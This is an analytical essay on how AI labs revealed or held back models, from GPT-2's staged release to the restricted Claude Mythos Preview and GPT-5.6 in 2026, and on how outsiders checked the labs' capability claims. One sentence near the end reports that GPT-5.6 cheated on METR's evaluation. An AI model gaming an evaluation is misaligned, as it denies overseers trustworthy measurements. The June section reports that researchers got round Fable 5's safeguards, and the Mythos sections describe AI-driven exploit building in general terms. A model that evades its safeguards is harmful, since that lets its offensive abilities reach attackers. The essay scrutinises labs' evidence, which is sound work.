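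## How did labs reveal models they held back before 2026?

The cryptography statement of December 2026 revealed that a result existed and almost nothing else. Over the previous seven years, starting with OpenAI's GPT-2, labs had tried less extreme ways to announce models they weren't ready to release.

### GPT-2, one size at a time

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model, trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text, could write several coherent paragraphs on many topics. OpenAI published a technical paper, benchmark scores, code for generating text and a version with 8% of the full model's 1.5 billion parameters. It withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code because it feared people would use GPT-2 for fake news, impersonation and spam.

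OpenAI disclosed that it had chosen its samples by hand, and estimated that the model wrote something reasonable about half the time on familiar topics and did worse on technical ones. The best-known sample, a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, carried a note that it had taken ten tries. But outsiders couldn't check these figures for the full model. Some journalists had early access under an embargo, while one researcher quoted by The Next Web complained that no researcher he knew of had seen the full model.

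In May OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release, publishing progressively larger versions so that people could study each one before the next came out.

| 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | Published alongside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A report on the first six months and a model-sharing contract |
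| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI released the last version of GPT-2 on 5 November, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). Older articles list the two smallest models at 117 and 345 million parameters, the figures OpenAI first used.

### What the delay revealed about misuse

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2. Staff watched forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. They found some talk of misusing the model, mostly from people who seemed to know little about the technology, but no large-scale misuse. OpenAI thought press coverage had prompted the talk, which had declined by mid-May. OpenAI's warning about misuse may therefore have created some of the interest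 that staff were monitoring.

OpenAI also shared its larger models with outside researchers. In a Cornell University survey, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from The New York Times. A person had selected the GPT-2 articles from the model's better attempts, as a propagandist would. In a later Cornell survey, readers rated the credibility of the 355-million-parameter version 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small difference between the last two as a reason to release the full model, since the 774-million version was already public.

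Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI thought a usable detector would need at least 99.9% accuracy. If 10,000 of a million articles were machine-written, a detector that was 95% accurate on both human and machine text would correctly flag 9,500 articles and wrongly flag 49,500.

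The sharing contract required partners to show OpenAI their manuscripts 30 days before submitting them. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. This power was narrower than Anthropic's right in 2026 to redact anything non-public from METR's report.

By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence that GPT-2 was being misused. The model may have been harmless, the delay may have worked, or people OpenAI couldn't observe, such as governments and skilled criminals, may have misused it. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this last possibility. OpenAI couldn't tell which explanation was right because it had watched only one model for nine months, with nothing to compare it to.

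### Was it a publicity stunt?

Many researchers criticized OpenAI for holding back GPT-2. In tweets collected by Packt Hub, Anima Anandkumar accused the company of spreading fear and preventing others from reproducing its work, and Mark Riedl argued that secrecy made the model seem more special than it was. Zachary Lipton called the technology "unremarkable", according to IEEE Spectrum. Yann LeCun joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop having babies.

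Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied that the aim was to start working out publication rules before anyone built something more dangerous. He said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that the field would need historical examples of handling high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold the full model from outside the company.

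Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, disagreed with the academics who saw nothing new in GPT-2. It was mainly a larger version of an earlier model, but showing that something is possible is often the hardest step in developing a technology. Howard estimated that another group could train a similar model in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Withholding GPT-2 would therefore delay similar models by a few months, but it would hold back small organisations much more than a foreign power trying to disrupt an election. Howard couldn't decide whether OpenAI should release it.

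The estimate proved fairly accurate. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Vanya Cohen, a recent master's graduate, had built a public version with a colleague, and argued that secrecy slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish a replica but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

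OpenAI gained from the attention, and it invited accusations of seeking publicity by briefing journalists before researchers. But if it had wanted only headlines, it wouldn't have needed to spend nine months on partnerships and monitoring and then give the model away. The paper also described the method well enough for outsiders to replicate the model, which let them test what it could do and check OpenAI's claim without the company's cooperation.

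### OpenAI changes its account

In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* said the company had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" at a time when it expected powerful AI to arrive in a sudden jump. The company now preferred iterative deployment, releasing increasingly capable systems and learning from how people use them.

Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and since left OpenAI, called this a rewriting of history. He replied that the GPT-2 release was already iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He said none of the caution had assumed a sudden jump, and he worried that the company was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming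 evidence of imminent danger.

Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, took a view of the history closer to Brundage's in *Our principles*. He called the fear about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry", but credited it with leading the company to iterative deployment.

Altman is probably right that GPT-2 did little harm, but that doesn't show the delay was a mistake. OpenAI didn't know in February 2019 how much harm the model would do, and it lost little by waiting nine months to give away a research model. Altman also runs a company that earns money by releasing models, so he has an interest in remembering caution as unnecessary.

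Releasing a model in increasing sizes did not catch on, although the Allen Institute for AI did something similar with its text generator Grover. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, labs afterward usually added safeguards and then released their models, until Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that testers wouldn't fear losing it for publishing unflattering results. The major labs still mostly choose their own testers.

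### GPT-3 behind an interface

In May 2020, OpenAI published a detailed paper on GPT-3 that gave the model's size as 175 billion parameters. In June it let selected customers send text to the model and receive replies through a programming interface, but kept the weights on its own servers. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for this approach: the interface would bring in money, smaller companies could not run such a large model themselves, and OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused it.

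Customers needed OpenAI's approval before launching a product that used GPT-3, but more than 300 applications were using the model by March 2021, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). That November, the company dropped the waiting list for developers in supported countries.

Outsiders could now test GPT-3 on their own questions and recover some facts OpenAI had not disclosed. OpenAI offered several versions of the model without stating their sizes, and the research collective EleutherAI worked out the sizes by running standard tests through the interface. Meta used the paper to build a model of similar size and ability, which it shared with researchers in 2022.

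But OpenAI could change or withdraw a model at any time. It shut down the original GPT-3 models in January 2024, so nobody outside the company can rerun an experiment on them, while anyone can still download GPT-2.

The interface made misuse easier to see and stop. OpenAI found that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most, which supports Altman's case for learning from use. OpenAI (2024) also reports working with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using later models. It could not have done this if the hackers had run the models on their own machines.

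OpenAI considered competition as well as safety when it decided what to release. In an October 2022 email to the board, quoted by Willison (2026), Altman said he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home. He thought doing so before a rival did would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding.

### Google's papers and OpenAI's waiting list

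Google and its sister company DeepMind published a lot about models that the public could not use. DeepMind's December 2021 paper on the language model Gopher gave the model's size (280 billion parameters), the make-up of its training data and its results on 152 tasks. In April 2022 Google described PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, and in May it described Imagen, which made pictures from written descriptions.

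Readers could study the methods closely but had to trust the results. Google published the 200 descriptions it had used to compare Imagen with its rivals. Anyone could try them on other systems, but not on Imagen. Solaiman warns that if the developer of a closed system shows only images of, for instance, animals and human silhouettes, outsiders can't tell how the model depicts people of different races.

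After ChatGPT became popular, Google started offering its language models to the public and disclosed less about them. When it put PaLM 2 into its products in May 2023, it did not state the model's size.

OpenAI opened its image model DALL·E 2 to the public within six months of publishing a paper on it in April 2022. It first gave access to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, then added up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list. It began inviting a million more in July and removed the waiting list in September. By then, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), more than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million images a day, and the company had used what it learned from them to improve its filters.

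Even the small group of early users allowed some independent checking that would have been impossible with OpenAI's gallery alone. Gary Marcus, Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson obtained ten images for each of 14 deliberately difficult descriptions. Five descriptions produced at least one fully correct image, but none produced ten.

OpenAI's waiting list gave it only limited control over the pace of release. According to Solaiman, Stability AI planned to release a competing model, Stable Diffusion, gradually, but someone leaked the weights 12 days after the first users got access. Once thousands of people could run a similar model at home, OpenAI's waiting list did much less to prevent misuse.

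### GPT-4 and Sora

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and made it available to paying ChatGPT subscribers the same day. The accompanying report gave dozens of test scores but left out the model's size, design, training data and computing power. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for the omissions.

Because people could use GPT-4, they could check some of what the report omitted. The programmer Horace He gave it 20 easy problems from the programming site Codeforces. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones, which suggested that the old ones were in its training data. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on the bar exam, but the legal scholar Eric Martínez later argued that the comparison group contained many people who had already failed. He estimated that GPT-4 scored below the 69th percentile against a more typical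 group.

On the day OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that its new Bing chatbot, in limited preview since February, had been running on the model. Some people had therefore been using GPT-4 without knowing it.

With Sora, which makes video from written descriptions, OpenAI went back to showing a model long before selling it. On 15 February 2024 it posted clips of up to a minute and a technical report that left out how it had built the model. Only safety testers and some artists and film-makers could use Sora. Altman invited people on the social network X to suggest scenes and posted the resulting clips within hours. These clips were better evidence than the prepared ones, but OpenAI still chose which requests to answer and did not disclose how many attempts each took.

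The number of attempts behind a demonstration mattered. The makers of *Air Head*, a short film about a man with a balloon for a head, had early access to Sora. One of them later guessed that they had generated about 300 times as much footage as they used. They also edited the images heavily. In November a group of artists briefly opened Sora to the public to protest against doing unpaid testing and publicity. They complained that OpenAI had to approve every clip before they could share it.

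OpenAI released Sora to paying subscribers in many countries on 9 December, nearly ten months after it showed the first clips. The product was a faster version called Sora Turbo, so customers did not get the model that OpenAI had first shown. The same happened with o3 a few months later.

### Access and disclosure

In these cases, labs decided separately on access (who could use a system, and how) and disclosure (what they told people about it). DeepMind disclosed a great deal about Gopher but gave the public no access. OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 to the public without revealing even the model's size. Bing's early users had access to GPT-4 before they had been told it existed.

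Access mostly helps outsiders check whether a result is genuine and repeatable, while disclosure helps more in checking the conditions under which it was produced and whether the model copied its answers. Each can partly substitute for the other. EleutherAI used access to work out the sizes of GPT-3's versions, and students used GPT-2's paper to rebuild the model. But rebuilding becomes less practical as models get more expensive. Very few organisations could have afforded to train their own GPT-4 in 2023, even from a complete description.

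Irene Solaiman, who had led the work on OpenAI's GPT-2 report, proposed the main scheme for ordering release decisions, a gradient that runs from fully closed to fully open through the six levels of access described in the first section. She places each system by how its developer first released it: Gopher and Imagen as fully closed, GPT-2 as staged, DALL·E 2 as hosted and GPT-3 as available through an interface. Systems toward the open end are easier for outsiders to audit but harder for the developer to control. Solaiman found that developers had closed or limited language models more often since GPT-2, and that the most open systems tended to come from groups founded to promote openness.

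The gradient is useful for discussing misuse, which depends heavily on who can get hold of a model. It is less useful for dating milestones, because the fully closed level includes both Gopher, which DeepMind described in a long paper, and a model that nobody outside its developer has heard of. Solaiman separately lists things a developer can disclose, such as test results, training data and a technical paper, but a system's place on the gradient doesn't show whether the public has learned of its abilities.

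Solaiman herself later criticised the focus on release in *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), pointing out that people may be unable to use a model even when its developer has made it available. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is more open than GPT-4, because anyone can download its weights. But running it took at least eight data-centre chips, at a total cost of about $200,000, while a GPT-4 customer could get an answer for a few cents. People who couldn't afford the chips could pay another company to run Llama, but they would then be using it through an interface on someone else's servers, much as they would use GPT-4.

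## What evidence came with the restricted models of 2026?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a language model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic considered Mythos so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that maintainers of important programs needed time to fix them first. About 50 organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, got access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model. People without access could read a 244-page system card, the first that Anthropic had published for a model it wasn't offering commercially, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

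Other people can check software flaws, so Anthropic could in principle have proved its claims about Mythos while keeping the model private. But publishing an unfixed flaw is dangerous, and in April nearly all the flaws Mythos had found were still unfixed.

### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic made its main claims in two launch-day posts, *Project Glasswing* (2026) and *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, a technical account by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026). An exploit is a program or input that takes advantage of a flaw, for example to crash a machine or take control of it.

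| Claim | What outsiders could check at launch | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser | A few patched examples, and hashes of some others | Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, though other Claude models had found some of them |
| It found nearly all of them without human steering | Only Anthropic's description of the method | Government tests in which the model worked alone on simulated networks |
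| It built working exploits far more often than earlier models | Nothing | The same government tests, and benchmarks by several organisations |
| Its judgements of how serious a flaw was were usually right | Nothing | Ratings by software maintainers, which were often lower |

Carlini and colleagues described their test conditions in useful detail. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, asked the model in a single paragraph to find a security flaw, and let it experiment. Many copies ran in parallel, each starting from a different file, and a final copy threw out trivial reports. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the most serious one. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues pointed out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

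Anthropic compared its models' ability to build exploits using Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already patched. Its previous best model, Opus 4.6, had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos did so 181 times. The test left out some of the browser's usual defences, so these exploits might not have worked on a user's machine.

Anthropic preferred to test models on undiscovered flaws because a model may have read about the known ones. When staff asked Mythos to exploit some known flaws in Linux, it referred to published instructions in a few cases. Carlini and colleagues wrote that with an undiscovered flaw, they could be certain the model hadn't seen the answer in training. That is nearly right, but a flaw that looks new to the person reporting it may already be in someone's bug tracker, and Anthropic later withdrew some findings because they duplicated known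 issues.

### Patched examples and sealed ones

Three of the findings that Anthropic described on launch day already had patches. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which has a reputation for security. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The third combined several flaws in Linux. Anyone who could read the code could compare the versions before and after the fix, so these examples were very good evidence that Mythos's best findings were real, but poor evidence that there were thousands more, because Anthropic had picked them.

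Anthropic extrapolated to the rest from 198 of the model's reports. Its contractors had reviewed these and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if that rate held for the remainder, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. The sampling error for 198 reports is only about 4 percentage points either way. A bigger problem is that the sample was not random, because Anthropic sent its most severe findings for review first.

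Anthropic also published hashes of documents about software flaws it couldn't yet describe. It promised to reveal each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. Until then, as Carlini and colleagues conceded, the hashed files could have been empty.

The handful of hashes has since grown into a public ledger with 7,349 entries. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that once the waiting period for a flaw ends, Anthropic normally publishes the underlying document so that anyone can check it against the hash. Anthropic says it never removes a hash and keeps withdrawn findings in the list with a label. This addresses the worry that a company might publish hashes for many claims and reveal only the good ones.

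The ledger has two weaknesses as evidence for a milestone. The commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date it computed the hash, so a sceptic needs an old copy of the page to confirm when an entry first appeared. Also, according to Anthropic, each sealed document gives the flaw's location and severity and the steps to reproduce it, but not which model found it or after how many attempts. A match therefore confirms what Anthropic knew, but readers must still take the company's word that Mythos found the flaw.

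### Partners and maintainers

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence. Mozilla considered Mythos as good as elite security researchers, although it hadn't found any entirely new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said the leading models had done a year's worth of attack testing in under three weeks, but that claim also covered OpenAI's models. Amazon Web Services said Mythos was better than earlier models and had helped it strengthen some of its best-tested code.

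These organisations used the model on their own software, which outsiders couldn't do. They aren't impartial, since Anthropic gave them free use, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Mythos through their cloud services. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* (2026) reports that Mozilla and Cloudflare each found hundreds of flaws in their own code with the model's help. These findings seem more persuasive than any partner's praise, because a software company gains little by admitting that its products had many flaws.

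Daniel Stenberg was the least impressed witness. He maintains curl, a data-transfer program that many other programs rely on. In May, he received a report of five Mythos findings described as confirmed. After hours of checking, only one remained, and it was low severity. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos found problems to a "higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools.

Curl is one of the most heavily audited programs, and people had already run several AI scanners on it. Epoch AI infers that those scanners had found everything Mythos would otherwise have found. One program can't establish that for software in general, and most software has had much less scrutiny than curl. Still, curl is a good test of whether Mythos could find problems that other tools couldn't, and it found few.

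### The government tests

The UK's AI Security Institute could test Claude Mythos Preview directly. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level hacking tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

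Three successes in ten attempts show that the model could do the task, but they are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The institute also reported the failures.

The simulated network had no defenders, and the model paid no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm, so the institute said it couldn't tell whether Mythos could attack a well-defended system. Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* gives this as the main reason for doubt. It is a fair objection to the larger fears about Mythos, though less so to Anthropic's narrower claim about finding and exploiting flaws.

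In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that it finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, previously unsolved one in 3 of 10. Shah concluded that Mythos had gained new abilities within a month. But according to Epoch AI, Glasswing partners had been using this stronger version since 7 April, so the institute's first test had apparently used an earlier version and understated the abilities of the model the partners had.

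The same mix-up affected comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. People who called the two models about equal were often looking at scores for the early Mythos, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-building, and put the partners' version about 7 months ahead of the recent trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The evidence that Mythos was a real advance in building exploits is therefore strong, though the size of the advance is uncertain and several of the scores came from the developers.

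### Could cheaper models have found the same flaws?

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Epoch AI found that 21 organisations published 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 average, and 262% more in May. The increase coincided with the arrival of Mythos, but also with up to $100 million of free computing. An older model with the same budget might have produced much of it. Opus 4.6 had already found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

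AISLE, a security start-up, said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But recognising a flaw in a preselected passage is much easier than finding it among millions of lines of code, and a model that flagged everything as suspicious would also flag every real flaw. A fair comparison would give the small models and Anthropic's the whole program and the same budget, and count the false alarms. Epoch AI knew of no suitable public benchmark that could still separate the leading models on this skill.

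Mythos may have done best at avoiding false alarms. Cloudflare and the curl maintainers both commented on how few there were, and Epoch AI suggests the reason is that the model can check a suspected flaw by trying to build an exploit for it. This is a less exciting claim than the one most people took away from the launch, but the improvement matters in practice because human checking is the slow and expensive part.

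### The November count

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, had been asking since April whether Glasswing was mainly marketing. His update on 9 November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), used Anthropic's own ledger. Anthropic had listed 37,966 findings and marked 217 as fixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) breaks down the ledger's 7,349 entries:

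| Status on 2 November 2026 | Entries |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates of other findings | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

Garrity called the results "a staggering failure". The numbers are right, but dividing 217 by 37,966 to get 0.6% is harsh, because most of the 37,966 were candidates that no person had reviewed, and maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't been told about. Of the flaws Anthropic had reported, it had marked about 4% as fixed.

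Even that is probably too low. Anthropic (2026) separately counts 629 reported flaws that maintainers have since patched, whether or not they replied to the report, which is 12% of the 5,087 it had reported. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, criticises VulnCheck for using only the lower number. Many of the reports were also recent. VulnCheck counted 2,096 entries waiting for a fix in September, so at least 2,770 of the 4,866 waiting in November had been added within two months. Yet Anthropic marked only 15 more as fixed in that time, so few of the older ones seem to have been fixed.

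A low fix rate mainly reflects how little time maintainers have. The share of findings that were real matters more to Anthropic's claim about capability. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. VulnCheck doubts this figure because of the many duplicates. Anthropic counts duplicates as valid, along with real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. That is reasonable for measuring whether the model invents flaws, but it overstates how much new and useful work the model has done.

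The 94.2% figure also covers only a sixth of the findings. Anthropic sent 3,225 reports straight to maintainers without an independent check, in many cases because the maintainers had asked for every finding. Stenberg's experience suggests that the unchecked reports are much less reliable. By November he had received 45 reports from Anthropic and published 34. Of those 34, he had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, with nine still to assess.

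Maintainers also rated flaws as less severe than the model did. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. This is hard to reconcile with the 89% agreement between Claude and Anthropic's contractors that Anthropic reported in April. The contractors and maintainers may have been rating different flaws, but maintainers also know better which parts of their program an attacker can reach.

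By VulnCheck's count, attackers had exploited two of the 442 officially catalogued flaws that Anthropic was credited with finding. Garrity concludes that the evidence didn't bear out the claimed danger. The figure doesn't really support that conclusion, because Anthropic reports flaws to maintainers privately and withholds the details so that attackers won't use them. The number would be low whether the programme was successful or pointless. The 442 also don't include every flaw found, because Glasswing's partners can fix flaws in their own products without crediting anyone.

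Both analysts have commercial interests. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, and KIberblick runs its own small AI-assisted search for them. KIberblick says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported, and credits this to checking every finding before sending it. Anthropic also relies on human review, which it describes as its bottleneck.

The count supports Anthropic's April claim of "thousands" of real flaws fairly well. It is less clear how many were serious and how many Mythos itself found. Anthropic's totals combine flaws found by Mythos and other Claude models since November 2025, five months before the announcement.

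### The Commerce Department steps in

In late May, Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release models like Mythos safely. Less than three weeks later, it released Claude Fable 5, a public model with Mythos-level abilities and safeguards that blocked or limited risky uses. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive ordered the company to cut off both models from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those it employed. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping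 US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the directive.

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* attributes this finding to researchers at Amazon. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and said it revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find. It also said that outside testers, including the US government and the UK institute, had helped attack the safeguards for thousands of hours before launch without finding a method that worked broadly.

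Anthropic had wanted people to believe in April that its model could do things others couldn't, but in June it had a strong incentive to argue that what the model did in this demonstration was ordinary. The claims could both be true, because the second concerned only what one narrow trick had got Fable 5 to do. But the public had no way to check, since it had only Anthropic's account of the demonstration and a government order that, according to Anthropic, didn't include the reasons for it.

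The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that the public could use the model again from 1 July. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". That analysis might have been valuable evidence if the government had published it.

### GPT-5.6 and Astra

Also in June, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models and gave access to only about 20 organisations. OpenAI said it had shown the government what the models could do before the launch and was limiting the preview at the government's request. It planned to make the models generally available within weeks, and objected to this kind of arrangement as a long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users and from people who defend computer systems.

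Accounts differ slightly on who chose the partners. OpenAI wrote that it had shared their participation with the government, which could mean only that it sent a list. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes them as organisations the government had approved. Either way, OpenAI wasn't the one arguing that the public should wait.

GPT-6 Astra had a shorter and more ordinary interruption. OpenAI delayed it in August and launched it in September. A company might delay a model because it is dangerous, because its safeguards are unfinished, because computing capacity is short or because the product has faults. The delay was therefore weak evidence about what Astra could do, and it mattered little once outsiders could test the model itself.

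| Case | Who limited access | Who could use it | What the developer published | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic | About 50 organisations, with roughly 150 more invited in June | System card, technical post, hashes and later a ledger | UK institute, maintainers, and security firms working for Anthropic |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | The Commerce Department, then Anthropic more broadly | No customers at first, and the public again from 1 July for Fable 5 | Its objections to the order | The government, in private |
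| GPT-5.6, June | OpenAI, at the government's request | About 20 organisations | Benchmark scores and prices | METR and SecureBio |
| GPT-6 Astra, August and September | OpenAI | The public, from September | Benchmark scores, some of which it later revised | ARC Prize, among others |

Anthropic was the only company to publish results that outsiders could verify without using the model, and it did so only for Mythos. This was partly luck, because software flaws are easy to check. If the model's alarming ability had been in persuasion or biology, Anthropic couldn't have cited patches as evidence. Even METR, an evaluator with generous access to GPT-5.6, couldn't get a usable measurement of that model because it cheated.

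### Is "too dangerous to release" evidence of capability?

A warning of this kind is some evidence that a model is capable, because companies with capable models have more reason to issue one. The strength of that evidence depends on how often a company with an ordinary model would issue the same warning. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has some alarming ability. If a company would issue a warning 60% of the time when its model had the ability and 30% of the time when it didn't, the warning should raise the forecaster's estimate to 46%. If the second figure were only 6%, the estimate should rise to 81%.

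The numbers are made up, but they show why it matters what a company gives up to support its claim. A company can easily say its model is frightening, and that reputation can attract customers and investors. Keeping a finished product off the market is more convincing, provided the company loses something by doing so. Anthropic lost potential sales of Mythos, but it planned to charge partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once their credits ran out, and the launch brought it enormous attention. A company that lacked the computers to serve everyone would lose even less by restricting access.

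"Too dangerous to release" is a vague claim, because it depends on a model's safeguards, what attackers can already get elsewhere and how quickly defenders can react, as well as on the model's abilities. Willison had only Anthropic's description to go on when he wrote *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) on launch day. Someone could agree that the restriction sounded necessary and still doubt that Mythos was much better than its predecessor, because even a modest improvement might be enough to overwhelm the people who fix software. In 2019 OpenAI worried about GPT-2, which could write fluent text but turned out to do little visible harm.

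A company can make its warning much better evidence by turning it into predictions that could fail. Anthropic did this in April when it published hashes of its descriptions of particular flaws and set deadlines for revealing them. If the deadlines had passed and Anthropic had no descriptions to match the hashes, the failure would have been public. It also helps if the danger is temporary. Once maintainers have patched a flaw, Anthropic no longer has a good reason to hide it, so outsiders can eventually check whether the secrecy was justified.

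Confirmation is even stronger evidence when it comes from people who would prefer the warning to be false. Mozilla, for example, did not want to learn that its browser had hundreds of flaws. A rival that tested Mythos and found it alarming would be more credible than Anthropic, as would a maintainer like Stenberg, who had been unimpressed before.

A few months without a disaster after a model is restricted are hard to interpret, as OpenAI found with GPT-2. GPT-5.5 is a partial comparison, since the public could use it from April and no wave of disasters followed. But it had safeguards and was weaker than Mythos at building exploits, so it can't show what would have happened if Anthropic had simply put Mythos on sale.

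## How long can a capability exist before the public learns of it?

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it on 14 March 2023. A few outsiders knew about it much sooner. Bill Gates wrote in 2023 that in September 2022 he had watched OpenAI's model correctly answer 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions from an advanced school biology exam. For the next six months, anyone forecasting AI progress from public information relied on out-of-date evidence.

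The delay before disclosure lasts until the public learns of a system and what it can do, and the delay before access lasts until the public can use it. For GPT-4 both ended on the same day, although some people had already been using it through Bing without being told. In two prominent cases from 2026, the two delays were very different.

| System | Existed by | Disclosed | Open to the public | Delay before disclosure | Delay before access |
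|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months | About 7 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 26 March (leak), 7 April (announcement) | Never, but the related Fable 5 on 9 June | 30 or 42 days | 105 days, counting Fable 5 |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | 5 September 2026 | 8 September 2026 | Not by 29 November | 3 days | At least 85 days |

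The "existed by" dates are the least certain part of the table. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos gives 24 February as the day an early version became available for internal use, after a 24-hour safety review. Anthropic had arranged the review because the model already looked very strong during training, so some of the ability must predate 24 February. The date for the mathematics model is the day it finished its Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI began training that model only on 28 August, so the public heard about it within 11 days.

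OpenAI later published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported on 29 November that the model behind most of the work was still not public, and identified it as the Navier–Stokes model. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wanted OpenAI to also publish the problems the model had failed to solve, which number in the thousands according to the company.

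A company can also announce a result before it releases the evidence. OpenAI said on 26 October that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory is mathematically sound. But it withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided whether they believed it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

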